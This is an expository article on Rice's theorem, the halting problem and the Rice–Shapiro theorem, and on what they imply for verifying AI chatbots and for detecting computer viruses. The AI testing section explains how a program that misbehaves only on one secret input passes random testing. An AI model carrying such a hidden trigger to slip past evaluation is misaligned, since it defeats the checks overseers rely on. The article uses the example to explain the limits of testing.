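# Rice's theorem and AI verification: what undecidability rules out and what it does not

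## The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of which problems algorithms can solve. It concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs a certain word, or whether it sorts every list correctly. According to the theorem, no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. It generalises an older result about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever finish.

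Rice's theorem came out of Henry Gordon Rice's doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, and he published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). Writers on artificial intelligence often cite it as proof that nobody can verify, align or contain an AI system. Whether it supports any of these conclusions depends on its exact conditions. The usual summary, that non-trivial properties of programs are undecidable, omits most of them.

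### Programs as partial functions

A program takes an input, works on it step by step, and either stops with an output or runs forever. Here is one that does both:

```python
def half(n):
    while n % 2 == 1:
        pass
    return n // 2
```

On the input 10 it returns 5. On the input 7 the loop never ends and no output ever comes. Mathematicians describe such a program as computing a partial function, a rule that gives at most one output for each input and on some inputs may give none. A partial function that has an output for every input is total. At the other extreme is the nowhere-defined function, which has no output for any input. This program computes it:

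```python
def loop(x):
    while True:
        pass
```

The proof of Rice's theorem depends on the nowhere-defined function, which counts as a function like any other.

A program is also a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, as a compiler does. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that such a machine can perform, given unlimited time and memory. Nearly all general programming languages are Turing-complete, so the choice of language makes little difference here. Hofstra (2007), in the lecture notes *Recursion Theory*, names several other models of computation, including register machines and the lambda calculus, that look very different but yield exactly the same computable functions. All of these models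 are idealisations that put no limit on the time or space a calculation may use, as Mundici and Sieg (1998) point out in *Computability theory*.

### Decidable, semi-decidable, extensional, non-trivial

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, whatever the input. Whether a number is prime is decidable. So is the question whether a program has more than twelve lines:

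```python
def is_long(program):
    return len(program.splitlines()) > 12
```

A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops and returns yes exactly when the answer is yes, and may otherwise run forever. Whether a program halts on a given input is a question of this kind, because one can simply run the program and wait (`run` stands for an interpreter, a program that executes other programs):

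```python
def confirm_halting(program, x):
    run(program, x)
    return True
```

Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts. If the program never halts, the run never gives an answer, and an observer cannot tell whether it will continue forever or just needs more time.

The remaining two terms apply to properties of programs. Compare:

```python
def double_a(n):
    return n + n

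def double_b(n):
    return 2 * n
```

The programs `double_a` and `double_b` have different text but compute the same function. A property is extensional, or semantic, if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. "Returns an even number for every input" is extensional, and both programs have it. A property is intensional if it can differ between programs that compute the same function. Length and running time are intensional, as is "contains a plus sign", which is true of `double_a` but not `double_b`. Hofstra defines extensionality using code numbers, one for each program. A set of codes is extensional if, whenever it contains one code for a function, it contains every code for that function.

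The property "halts when given its own text as input" is not extensional, although it sounds similar to "halts on the input 12", which is. Hofstra shows this with a program that halts on exactly one input, its own text. Adding an idle line to the program changes its text but not the function it computes, so the new program still halts only on the old text and does not halt on its own.

A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, giving at most one output for each input is a trivial property because every program has it.

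### Why halting is undecidable

Suppose that somebody has written `halts(p, x)`, an algorithm that always stops and returns the right answer to the question whether program `p` halts on input `x`. The standard refutation, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present it, uses `halts` as a part of a new program:

```python
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
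        while True:
            pass
    else:
        return 0
```

Given a program `p`, `q` calls `halts` to find out whether `p` would halt on its own text, then does the opposite. When `q` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts(q, q)` returns yes and stops at once if it returns no. Both answers are wrong, and `halts` must return one of them, so `halts` cannot exist.

The same argument also shows how to construct a case on which any proposed halting checker fails, without supposing that a correct checker exists. Given a proposed checker, we can build `q` around it. The checker then fails on `q` with input `q`, either by answering wrongly or by never answering. If it never answers, we can still tell that `q` does not halt on that input, because `q` is waiting for the checker to return.

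Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, which Hamkins and Nenu find only partly accurate. The word "halt" does not occur in that paper, and Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, and also whether it ever prints a given symbol. The familiar self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Hamkins and Nenu trace the first printed use of the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. The result circulated among programmers as folklore. The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) wrote to *The Computer Journal* that Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he had promptly forgotten the details. His letter gave a three-line proof using a routine that runs the supposed checker on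 its own code, loops if the result is "terminates", and returns otherwise.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to every non-trivial extensional property of programs. The proof uses a reduction, which converts every instance of the halting problem into a question about whether some program has a given property of this kind. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide halting.

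Let P be a non-trivial extensional property, and suppose that V is an algorithm that, given any program, always halts and correctly reports whether the program has P. Because P is extensional, either all programs that compute the nowhere-defined function have P or none do.

Take the case in which they lack it. Since P is non-trivial, some program `b` has P. Now let `a` be any program and `i` any input, and let the task be to find out whether `a` halts on `i`. Write down the following program:

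```python
def t(x):
    a(i)          # run a on i and discard the result
    return b(x)
```

If `a` halts on `i`, then `t` gets past its first line on every input and then behaves as `b` does, so it computes the same function as `b` and has P. If `a` never halts on `i`, then `t` never gets past its first line on any input, so it computes the nowhere-defined function and lacks P. Hence `t` has P exactly when `a` halts on `i`, and running V on `t` decides whether `a` halts on `i`. This procedure always finishes, because it only writes out the text of `t`, without running it, and then runs V, which always stops by assumption. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so V cannot exist.

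In the other case, the programs that compute the nowhere-defined function have P, so we choose a program `b` that lacks P and build `t` in the same way. Then `t` lacks P exactly when `a` halts on `i`, so reversing V's answer tells us whether `a` halts on `i`. A careless version of the proof goes wrong in choosing `b`. If `b` and the programs that compute the nowhere-defined function all have P or all lack it, then `t` has the same status whether or not `a` halts on `i`, and we can't use V's answer to tell which is the case.

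Rice stated the result for sets of numbers rather than for functions. He considered the recursively enumerable sets, which are those whose members some program can produce as its outputs. He showed that an algorithm can decide from a program whether its set of outputs belongs to a given class only if the class is trivial, meaning that it contains all recursively enumerable sets or none. The version for functions implies his, because a program's set of outputs depends only on the function it computes.

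### An example: "never outputs the word ATTACK"

Suppose a firm wants a tool that examines any program and reports whether it can ever output the word ATTACK. A specification is an exact statement of the property to be proved. Here, the specification is that the program never outputs ATTACK on any input.

The property is extensional, since it refers only to inputs and outputs. It is non-trivial: a program that always returns OK has it, and a program that always returns ATTACK lacks it. As for a program that computes the nowhere-defined function, it never outputs anything, so in particular it never outputs ATTACK, and it has the property. A program that hangs forever is safe in this sense, if useless. So `b` must be a program that lacks the property, and the simplest choice gives

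```python
def t(x):
    a(i)          # run a on i and discard the result
    return "ATTACK"
```

If `a` halts on `i`, `t` outputs ATTACK on every input. If `a` does not halt on `i`, `t` never outputs anything at all. A tool that could tell harmless programs from harmful ones without fail would therefore decide whether `a` halts on `i`, for every `a` and `i`. (Discarding the result matters. Otherwise `a` might itself output the word and spoil the argument.)

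A text search can wrongly reject `t`, because it finds the word in the last line even when `a` runs forever and that line never runs. It also misses programs that assemble the word from single letters.

This example is very close to Turing's 1936 result that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu treat printing and halting as almost the same problem. Changing a program to print a special symbol just before it stops turns the halting problem into the printing problem, and making a program stop when it prints that symbol does the reverse. They also prove the printing result directly, without using the halting problem. With the word ATTACK in place of Turing's symbol, their program takes another program `p` and uses the supposed checker to determine whether `p` would print ATTACK when run on its own text. If so, their program stops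 without printing. If not, it prints ATTACK. When run on its own text, their program therefore prints ATTACK if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

### The conditions

Each condition of the theorem does some work in the proof.

- The input may be any program in a Turing-complete language. The program `t` contains an arbitrary program `a`, and the contradiction arises only if V must accept every `t` of this form. If V has to deal only with programs from some narrower class, the class may contain no such `t`.
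- Time, memory and inputs are unbounded. No limit applies to how long `a` may run before it halts, to how much it may store on the way, or to the number of inputs on which `t` may be tried.
- The property is extensional and non-trivial. Non-triviality supplies `b`. Extensionality carries the status of `b` over to `t`, which is a different and longer text. For a property such as "has at most twelve lines" that step fails, and deciding it is easy. Other intensional properties are hard for reasons of their own.
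- The answer must always come and always be right. If V may return "don't know", run forever or make occasional mistakes, its answer on `t` need not settle whether `a` halts.

From here on, a general-purpose verifier means an algorithm that, given any program in a Turing-complete language, always stops and correctly reports whether the program has a given property. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for every non-trivial extensional property. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. But for these properties, no verifier can always stop and be both sound and complete for all programs. A sound verifier that always stops must therefore fail to certify some programs that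 have the property, and a warning about such a program is a false alarm.

Halting is decidable for a deterministic program that has a fixed amount of memory and receives no further input. If the program has m bits of memory in all, counting the record of which instruction comes next, it can be in at most 2^m different states. If it has not stopped after 2^m steps, it has been in some state twice and must repeat the same cycle forever. Hamkins and Nenu remark that repeating loops are the easy part of the halting problem, since one can recognise a repetition when it occurs. The difficult cases are computations that neither stop nor repeat, and these cannot occur with a fixed memory. In practice, however, the limit of 2^m steps is often too large to use. For one million bits, about 125 kilobytes, 2^m has some 300,000 digits, and no computer will ever count that far.

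The conditions of Rice's theorem are sufficient for undecidability but not necessary. If one fails, the theorem no longer applies, and the question may be easy to decide, decidable only with an impractical amount of computation, or undecidable for another reason.

### For every verifier there is a program

Most misuse of the theorem comes from reversing the order of its quantifiers. What the proof establishes is this:

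> For every verifier there is a program on which it fails.

It does not establish this:

> There is a program on which every verifier fails.

The program in the true statement depends on the verifier. A second proof, which Hofstra gives, makes the dependence visible. Let `good` be a program with the property and `bad` one without it, and let V be any candidate for a general-purpose verifier. By a theorem of Kleene's, a program can make use of its own text, so one can write

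```python
def c(x):
    if V(text_of_c):
        return bad(x)
    else:
        return good(x)
```

If V certifies `c`, then `c` computes the same function as `bad` and lacks the property. If V rejects `c`, then `c` computes the same function as `good` and has the property. V is therefore wrong about `c` in both cases. A different verifier W may well be right about `c`, because `c` contains V and not W. To show that W also fails, one has to write another program that contains W.

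The reversed statement is false, and for a reason that sounds like a trick. Fix one program and one property, and consider these two algorithms:

```python
def always_yes(program):
    return True

def always_no(program):
    return False
```

The question of whether one fixed program has a given property is always decidable in the technical sense. The program either has the property or lacks it, so either an algorithm that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct. The same holds for any finite list of programs, because a table with the right entries is an algorithm, even if nobody knows which entries are right. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, so it makes no sense to call the behaviour of one particular program, such as a given flight controller, undecidable by Rice's theorem.

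The existence of a right algorithm does not help anyone who wants to know which one it is. Hamkins and Nenu use a program that searches for twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A variant of it reads

```python
def next_twin(n):
    while True:
        n = n + 1
        if is_prime(n) and is_prime(n + 2):
            return n
```

This program halts on every input if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes, which was an open question in 2024. One of `always_yes` and `always_no` gives the correct answer, but justifying the choice requires a proof in number theory.

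How hard such a proof is to find depends on the program and on which way the answer goes. The record of a finished run proves that a program halts on a given input, but proving that it never halts requires an argument. No fixed proof system contains all the arguments needed. Suppose that a system proves only true statements, that a computer can check its proofs, and that it contains a proof of non-halting for every program and input on which the program does not halt. Then one could decide halting by running the program while generating all possible proofs one after another, until either the program stops or a proof appears that it never will. Since halting is undecidable, any system that proves only true statements and has computer-checkable proofs must lack a proof for some non-halting program. Which program that is depends on the system, and a stronger system may well prove what was missing.

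Rice's theorem implies that any verifier that always halts fails on infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, a finite table of corrections would make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. But infinitely many failures can still be a tiny fraction of all programs, just as only one integer in a billion is a multiple of a billion, though there are infinitely many such multiples. The theorem doesn't establish what fraction of all programs a verifier fails on, or what fraction of the programs that people actually write.

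Rice gave his theorem a drastic reading, that no effective general method can extract any information at all about a set from a program that produces it, but he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Turing had made a similar observation in 1936, when he proved that no general process can tell which machines go on printing digits forever and remarked in a footnote that one can often show it for certain classes of machines. He also considered the infinite sequence of right answers, one for each possible machine. As far as anyone then knew, he wrote, it might be possible to calculate any desired number of its terms, "but not by a uniform process". After enough terms, one would need an essentially new method to get more.

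### Programs that always halt

The proof above relies on a program `a` that may run forever. Rice showed in the same paper that a large group of properties remain undecidable even when we consider only programs that halt on every input. His Theorem 8 concerns a verifier that must stop with a correct answer whenever the program it examines always halts, but may do anything on other programs. No such verifier exists for a property of a program's set of outputs if some always-halting programs have that property and others lack it.

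The ATTACK example shows how this can be. Given any program `a` and input `i`, let `t` be the program

```python
def t(n):
    if halts_within(a, i, n):     # run a on i for at most n steps
        return "ATTACK"
    return "OK"
```

This program halts on every input, because it simulates only `n` steps of `a`. If `a` never halts on `i`, `t` returns OK on all inputs. If `a` halts on `i` after, say, 5,000 steps, `t` returns OK for every `n` below 5,000 and ATTACK for every other `n`. So `t` returns ATTACK on some input exactly when `a` halts on `i`, and a method for deciding either question would also decide the other.

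A small change gives the general case. Suppose that outputs are whole numbers from 0 upwards and that the set of all whole numbers lacks the property in question. Some always-halting program `s` has the property. Let `u(n)` be `s(n)` if `a` does not finish on `i` within `n` steps. If `a` finishes after `k` steps, let `u(n)` be `n - k` for every `n` from `k` onwards. If `a` never halts, `u` has exactly the same outputs as `s`, so it has the property. If `a` halts, the outputs of `u` are all the whole numbers, so it lacks the property. If the set of all whole numbers has the property, the same construction works with an `s` that lacks it, and the answers are reversed.

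Rice noted that a further restriction, to the primitive recursive functions, does not help. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they begin. A language with only such loops is not Turing-complete, and every program in it halts, but questions about a program's behavior on infinitely many inputs can still be undecidable.

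By contrast, one can decide whether an always-halting program outputs ATTACK on the input 1,000 by running it on that input. Over all programs, this property is undecidable by Rice's theorem, because it is extensional and non-trivial. Theorem 8 does not apply because the property concerns the output at one particular input, which one cannot determine from the set of all outputs. The same method works for any finite list of inputs, with one run for each, though the runs may take too long to be practical.

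## Which properties a finite run can settle

By Rice's theorem, no non-trivial extensional property of programs is decidable. Some, but not all, of these properties are still semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm them when they hold. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, a refinement of Rice's result, explains the difference. Roughly, a property is semi-decidable only if, for each program that has it, finitely many of the program's outputs guarantee it.

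### Searching for a forbidden output

Take the question whether a program outputs ATTACK on at least one input, where the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Trying them in order fails on a program like this one:

```python
def p(n):
    while n == 1:
        pass
    if n == 3:
        return "ATTACK"
    return "OK"
```

On the input 1 the program loops forever, so a search that waits for each run to finish never gets as far as 3. The remedy is to run the inputs in parallel and keep adding new ones while the old runs continue:

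```python
def find_attack(p):
    r = 0
    while True:
        r = r + 1
        for n in range(r):                            # inputs 0 to r - 1
            if output_within(p, n, r) == "ATTACK":    # run p on n for at most r steps
                return n
```

Round `r` gives `r` steps to each of the first `r` inputs. If we count each executed line below the `def` as one step, `p` needs three steps to answer 0, 2 or 3, and the search goes like this:

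| Round | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no output yet | | | |
| 2 | no output yet | no output yet | | |
| 3 | OK | no output yet | OK | |
| 4 | OK | no output yet | OK | ATTACK |

The search stops in round 4 and returns 3. In general, if a program outputs ATTACK on the input `n` after `s` steps, the search stops no later than round `n + 1` or round `s`, whichever is larger. So "outputs ATTACK on some input" is semi-decidable. If `p` returned OK on 3 as well, the search would never end, and an observer could not conclude at any round that `p` never outputs ATTACK.

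### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

A finite part of a function is a finite table of some of its inputs and their outputs. For example, {0 → OK, 3 → ATTACK} is a finite part of the function that `p` computes. The empty table is a finite part of every function. Each finite table is also a computable function, because a program can look up the inputs in the table and loop forever on all others. The empty table corresponds to the nowhere-defined function. Since finite tables are computable functions, they can have or lack a given extensional property.

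One function extends another if it gives the same output wherever the other gives one. It may also give outputs where the other gives none. The theorem states that if an extensional property P is semi-decidable, then

- every computable function that has P has a finite part that has P, and
- every computable function that extends a function with P also has P.

Together these mean that a finite amount of behaviour establishes the property, and nothing the program does on other inputs can change that.

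The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A single entry in a table establishes the property "halts on at least one input that is the text of a program that never halts on its own text", and further entries cannot undo it. Yet no program can confirm this property in general or list all the tables that establish it, because either task would require recognising the programs that never halt on their own text.

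An extensional property is semi-decidable if and only if some program can list finite tables such that a function has the property exactly when it extends at least one of them. For "outputs ATTACK on some input", the list is {0 → ATTACK}, {1 → ATTACK}, {2 → ATTACK} and so on. A parallel search like the one above can then confirm the property by running the program on more and more inputs and comparing its outputs with more and more tables until one table matches in full.

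The list has to show where each table ends. Rice (1956), in *On completely recursively enumerable classes and their key arrays*, describes a finite set as given "explicitly" when we have both its number of elements and a way of producing them. Without that number, we could match every entry seen so far and still not know whether another was coming.

### Rice's key arrays

Most of this is already in Rice's 1953 paper. He worked with the set of a program's outputs, so for him a finite part was a finite subset. He defined a key array as a computable list of finite sets, called key sets. A key array determines the class of all recursively enumerable sets that have at least one key set as a subset. His Theorem 2 shows that every such class is semi-decidable. The procedure runs all programs in parallel and lists a program as confirmed as soon as its outputs so far include a whole key set. Rice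 thought this method "as general as any procedure can be", and conjectured that every semi-decidable class has a key array.

Rice proved parts of the conjecture. His Theorem 6 shows that a class is not semi-decidable if it contains a finite set but omits some larger set that includes it. This proves the condition about extensions when the starting set is finite. He also proved that a non-empty semi-decidable class cannot consist only of infinite sets. But these two results do not rule out a semi-decidable class that contains the set of even numbers and none of its finite subsets, as long as the class also contains some other finite set, such as {1}, and every set that includes it.

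Rice's paper derives the theorem now named after him as a corollary of results about semi-decidable classes. Any non-empty semi-decidable class contains some finite set and every set that includes it, so it contains the set of all whole numbers. If a class is decidable, both the class and its complement are semi-decidable. If neither were empty, both would contain the set of all whole numbers, which is impossible.

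Hoyrup's *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) credits the completed theorem to Norman Shapiro's *Degrees of computability* (1956). Others may also have completed it, since Rice's 1956 follow-up paper refers to an unpublished manuscript by Robert McNaughton and a 1955 abstract by John Myhill on closely related questions.

### The proof

The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. Halting is semi-decidable, so if non-halting were too, running the two methods side by side would decide halting, which is impossible.

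Let C be an algorithm that confirms P. If either condition of the theorem failed, then for any program `a` and input `i` we could write a program `t` that has P exactly when `a` never halts on `i`. Running C on `t` would then confirm that `a` never halts on `i`.

Suppose that the condition about extensions fails. Then some function `f` has P, and some function `g` extends `f` but lacks P. Write

```python
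def g_after_a(x):
    a(i)                                   # run a on i and discard the result
    return g(x)

def t(x):
    return first_output(f, g_after_a, x)   # run both on x in parallel
```

If `a` never halts on `i`, only `f` can supply an output, so `t` computes the same function as `f` and has P. If `a` halts on `i`, `t` computes the same function as `g`, because `g` gives the same output as `f` wherever `f` produces one, and elsewhere only `g` can supply one. So `t` lacks P.

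Suppose instead that the condition about finite parts fails. Then some function `f` has P although none of its finite parts does. Write

```python
def t(x):
    if halts_within(a, i, x):              # run a on i for at most x steps
        while True:
            pass
    return f(x)
```

If `a` never halts on `i`, `t` never enters the loop, so it computes the same function as `f` and has P. If `a` halts after `k` steps, `t` gives no output for any input of `k` or more, so it computes only a finite part of `f`, which lacks P by assumption. If either condition failed, C could therefore be used to confirm non-halting, which is impossible, so both conditions must hold.

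The list of tables is now easy to build. Rauzy, in *exercise sheet no. 3 for Computability in mathematics*, hints that the list should consist of all the finite sets that have the property. For functions, we write every finite table as a program, run C on all of these programs in parallel, and list each table that C confirms. By the two conditions, a function has P exactly when it extends a table on this list.

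### "Never outputs ATTACK" and "always gives an acceptable answer"

The theorem makes it easy to show that a property is not semi-decidable. "Never outputs ATTACK" is the complement of the property that the parallel search confirms. The nowhere-defined function has this property, but one of its extensions, the function that returns ATTACK on every input, does not. So no algorithm can confirm the property for every program that has it.

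The same argument covers any non-trivial extensional property of programs that hang on every input. Every function extends the nowhere-defined one, so if such a property were semi-decidable, all functions would have it and it would be trivial. Many safety requirements, such as never revealing a password or never recommending a lethal dose of a drug, have this form because a program that does nothing meets them.

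A stricter requirement is that the program answer every input and that every answer be acceptable. Suppose OK is an acceptable answer. The program that always returns OK meets this requirement, but no finite table does, because a finite table leaves almost all inputs unanswered. So the requirement is not semi-decidable. Its complement, "leaves some input unanswered or gives some unacceptable answer", is not semi-decidable either, because the nowhere-defined function has that property but can be extended to the function that always returns OK, which lacks it.

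By asking for an answer every time, one therefore loses the ability to refute the claim in every case where it is false. A parallel search still finds any unacceptable answer. What it cannot establish is that an answer will never come. A deadline solves this problem. If the program must answer within, say, 1,000 steps plus 100 for each digit of the input, a missed deadline is a visible failure, and the search will find one if there is one. (With a deadline the property is no longer extensional, because it concerns running time.)

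### What the program's text adds

The algorithm C receives the whole text of a program and may analyse it in any way. But for programs in a Turing-complete language, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, as Hoyrup puts it, says that the extensional properties one can confirm from the text are exactly those one could confirm by asking for the function's outputs without seeing any code.

For programs that always halt, however, Richard Friedberg found in 1958 a property that one can confirm from the text but not from outputs alone. If a language contains only programs that always halt, the text can even make it possible to decide a property that no finite number of outputs would confirm. Hoyrup's examples are artificial, but the following case shows how they work. Number the programs of the language 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call a function `f` simple if, for every `n`, some program with a number no higher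 than `n` agrees with `f` on all inputs below `n`. Suppose we have the text of `f` and it is program 50. Program 50 meets the condition for every `n` from 50 onwards, so we only need to check the values from 0 to 49, and each check consists of finitely many runs that all halt. Someone who sees only the outputs can never confirm that `f` is simple, because the next output might be one that none of the low-numbered programs gives.

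In this example, all that mattered about the text was the number 50, an upper limit on the function's complexity. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, proved that, in general, a program for an object provides as much information as a description of the object together with any upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the size of the shortest program that computes the object. For functions, the description amounts to access to the outputs.

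### Testing AI systems

This section's results apply to AI systems to the extent that we can treat those systems as programs in a Turing-complete language. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves Rice's theorem for a formal model of recurrent neural networks, which are networks with loops.

A developer's claim that a chatbot never explains how to make nerve gas has the same form as "never outputs ATTACK". One transcript in which the chatbot explains it permanently refutes the claim. If input length is unlimited, no finite set of harmless transcripts can logically confirm the claim, because infinitely many inputs remain untested and the chatbot may fail on one of them. This would be true of any black box, even without the Rice–Shapiro theorem. The theorem shows that access to the program does not provide a general method of confirmation either.

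Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Counting the random numbers as part of the input makes the chatbot a function again, but a harmless reply then shows only that the prompt is harmless with those random numbers. Refutation also requires somebody to recognise a bad output. This is easy for a forbidden word, but if the forbidden output is a program that would do damage when run, judging a transcript can be as hard as the original problem.

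The asymmetry between refuting and confirming depends on unbounded inputs. A system that accepts at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has finitely many possible inputs. In principle one could test them all, although there are about 10^4,699 of the full length alone.

More importantly, tests are not the only evidence. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once:

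```python
def parity(n):
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return "EVEN"
    return "ODD"
```

This program never outputs ATTACK, because neither of its two return statements returns that word. This one-line proof covers every whole-number input, which no amount of testing could do. The Rice–Shapiro theorem implies only that no single method of proof will work for every program that never outputs ATTACK. Such proofs may still exist for many individual programs, including long and useful ones.

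Where no proof is available, random testing can support a statistical claim. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n, which is less than e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, this probability is less than e^(−3), or about 0.0498. If all n tests pass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that a rate of 3/n or higher would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a perfect record. This does not mean that the rate is below 3/n with a probability of 95%, which would also depend on how likely various failure rates were before the test.

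After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% (the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 0.299%). Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is one in a thousand, and a service that answers ten million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day without exceeding it.

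The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. Suppose a program returns ATTACK on one secret string of 20 letters and OK on every other input. There are about 2 × 10^28 strings of 20 letters, so tests with random strings will practically never find the secret one. The tester will correctly conclude that the program fails on fewer than 3/n of random strings, but a user who knows the secret string can make it fail every time. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for bad inputs, because his inputs don't come from the tester's distribution.

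The test inputs also need to be independent, because a tester may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one prompt than from the prompt itself. And if developers correct a system until it passes a fixed set of tests, its perfect record on those tests no longer supports the bound, because they chose the system for that record. They would need to draw new inputs and test it again.

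## Computer virus detection since 1984

The first research on computer viruses included a proof that no program can detect all of them without error. An industry selling virus detectors developed anyway. Unlike most software verifiers, these products have to deal with people who deliberately write programs to defeat them.

### Cohen's definition

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, conceived his first virus on 3 November 1983 as an experiment for a security seminar. The computer scientist Leonard Adleman thought of the name "virus". Cohen wrote up the work in 1984. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987), defines a virus as a program that infects others, which means changing them so that they contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". An infected program can infect others, so a virus spreads wherever users share programs.

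Cohen tried his virus on a shared Unix computer with the administrators' permission. He put it into a new graphics program, which he announced on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks he gained full control of the system in under an hour, once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

Cohen's definition of a virus is about copying and does not mention harm. He described a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself so it can decompress the program when needed. He also pointed out that a compiler is a virus by this definition when it compiles a new version of itself.

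### The contradiction

The argument against a perfect detector is already present in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Suppose that `D` takes the text of any program and correctly reports whether it is a virus. Then one can write

```python
def cv():
    if not D(text_of_cv):
        infect_another_program()
```

`cv` infects another program, and is therefore a virus, exactly when `D` classifies it as not a virus.

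This is the same construction as in the second proof of Rice's theorem above. The proof by reduction would instead use an arbitrary program `a` and input `i`:

```python
def t():
    simulate(a, i)                    # a cannot change any files
    copy_into_another_program(text_of_t)
```

Here `t` infects another program exactly when `a` halts on `i`, so perfect virus detection is at least as hard as the halting problem. Cohen's argument instead constructs, for each detector, a program on which that detector fails.

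Both arguments count a program as a virus only if it can infect something when it runs. The text of `cv` contains an infection routine whatever `D` reports. If containing such a routine were enough to make a program a virus, `D` could correctly flag `cv` and there would be no contradiction. A scanner that searches for known routines solves this easier problem, but it also flags some programs whose routine never runs.

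Cohen also showed that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. He imagined two versions that each run such a checker on the pair. If it reports that they are equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it reports that they are not, neither prints anything and they behave identically. So having one version of a virus does not give a general method for recognising the others.

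### Is "being a virus" extensional?

Rice's theorem covers only extensional properties, which depend on the function a program computes and not on how its code is written. A virus acts by changing files, so to treat it as computing a function, we have to count everything in the computer's storage before the run as its input and everything there after the run as its output. Under this definition, two programs that compute the same function make the same changes to the same files.

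The phrase "a copy of itself" refers to the program's text. Suppose `v` is a virus that writes its own text into other programs, and `w` is `v` with an added line that does nothing, except that `w` still writes the text of `v`. The two programs compute the same function. If a copy must match the original letter for letter, `v` is a virus and `w` is not, so being a virus is not an extensional property.

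Cohen's phrase "possibly evolved" can also be read more broadly, so that a copy is any program that computes the same function as the original. On this reading `w` is a virus too. The property is extensional, because if two programs compute the same function and one of them writes out a program that computes it, so does the other. It is also non-trivial, so Rice's theorem applies. On the literal reading the theorem does not apply, but detection is still undecidable, because the program `t` above writes out its own text if `a` halts and writes nothing otherwise.

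Neither reading fits a virus whose versions behave differently from one another. In 1989 Cohen therefore defined viruses in terms of sets of programs. When a given machine runs any program in such a set, it writes a program from the set elsewhere in its memory. Under this definition, whether something is a virus also depends on the machine. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, who restates the definition, cites Cohen's proof that on some machines every sequence of symbols is a virus and on others none is.

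*A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection* (Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, 1998) objects to using Turing machines to model viruses. A Turing machine has no other programs for a virus to infect, and it does not limit the time or memory available for inspection. The paper defines infection relative to an environment that assigns programs to names, and requires an infected program to seem the same as the original on most inputs. The test for this similarity must be too fast to read the whole memory, because several detection problems would be trivial for a user who could inspect everything at every step. In this framework, it makes no sense to ask whether a program `p` is a virus without reference to an environment.

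Users want to know whether a program does something unwanted, and none of these definitions captures that. Thimbleby and colleagues observe that a developer who recompiles programs and replaces system files does much the same things as an attacker, so the two are hard to distinguish on technical grounds alone. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would need a specification of what counts as unwanted.

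### Adleman's classification

*An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (Adleman, 1988) treats a virus as a function that turns every program into an infected form. Depending on the state of the system, an infected program does damage unrelated to the original program, performs the original task and infects other programs, or performs only the original task. Adleman assumed that the infecting function always produces an output and that the system has fixed numbers of programs and data files.

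Adleman proved that the set of programs that compute his viruses is Π₂-complete. A Π₂ question has the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...?", where a computer can check each pair x and y in finite time. Such a question is Π₂-complete if every other question of this form reduces to it. The standard example is whether a program halts on every input, meaning that for every input there is a number of steps after which it stops. Neither this question nor its negation is semi-decidable, so the same holds for whether a program computes one of Adleman's viruses.

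*On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective* (Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion, 2006) shows that detecting a virus can be as hard as deciding whether a program computes a given function. It models the spread of a virus with a function B, which combines a virus v and a host program p into an infected program B(v, p). A program v is a virus for B if running v on p and x always has the same result as running B(v, p) on x. Suppose t is a total computable function and B(v, p) is a program that returns t(p, x) on input x, whatever v is. Then v is a virus for B exactly when it computes t, and deciding whether a program computes a given total function is Π₂-complete.

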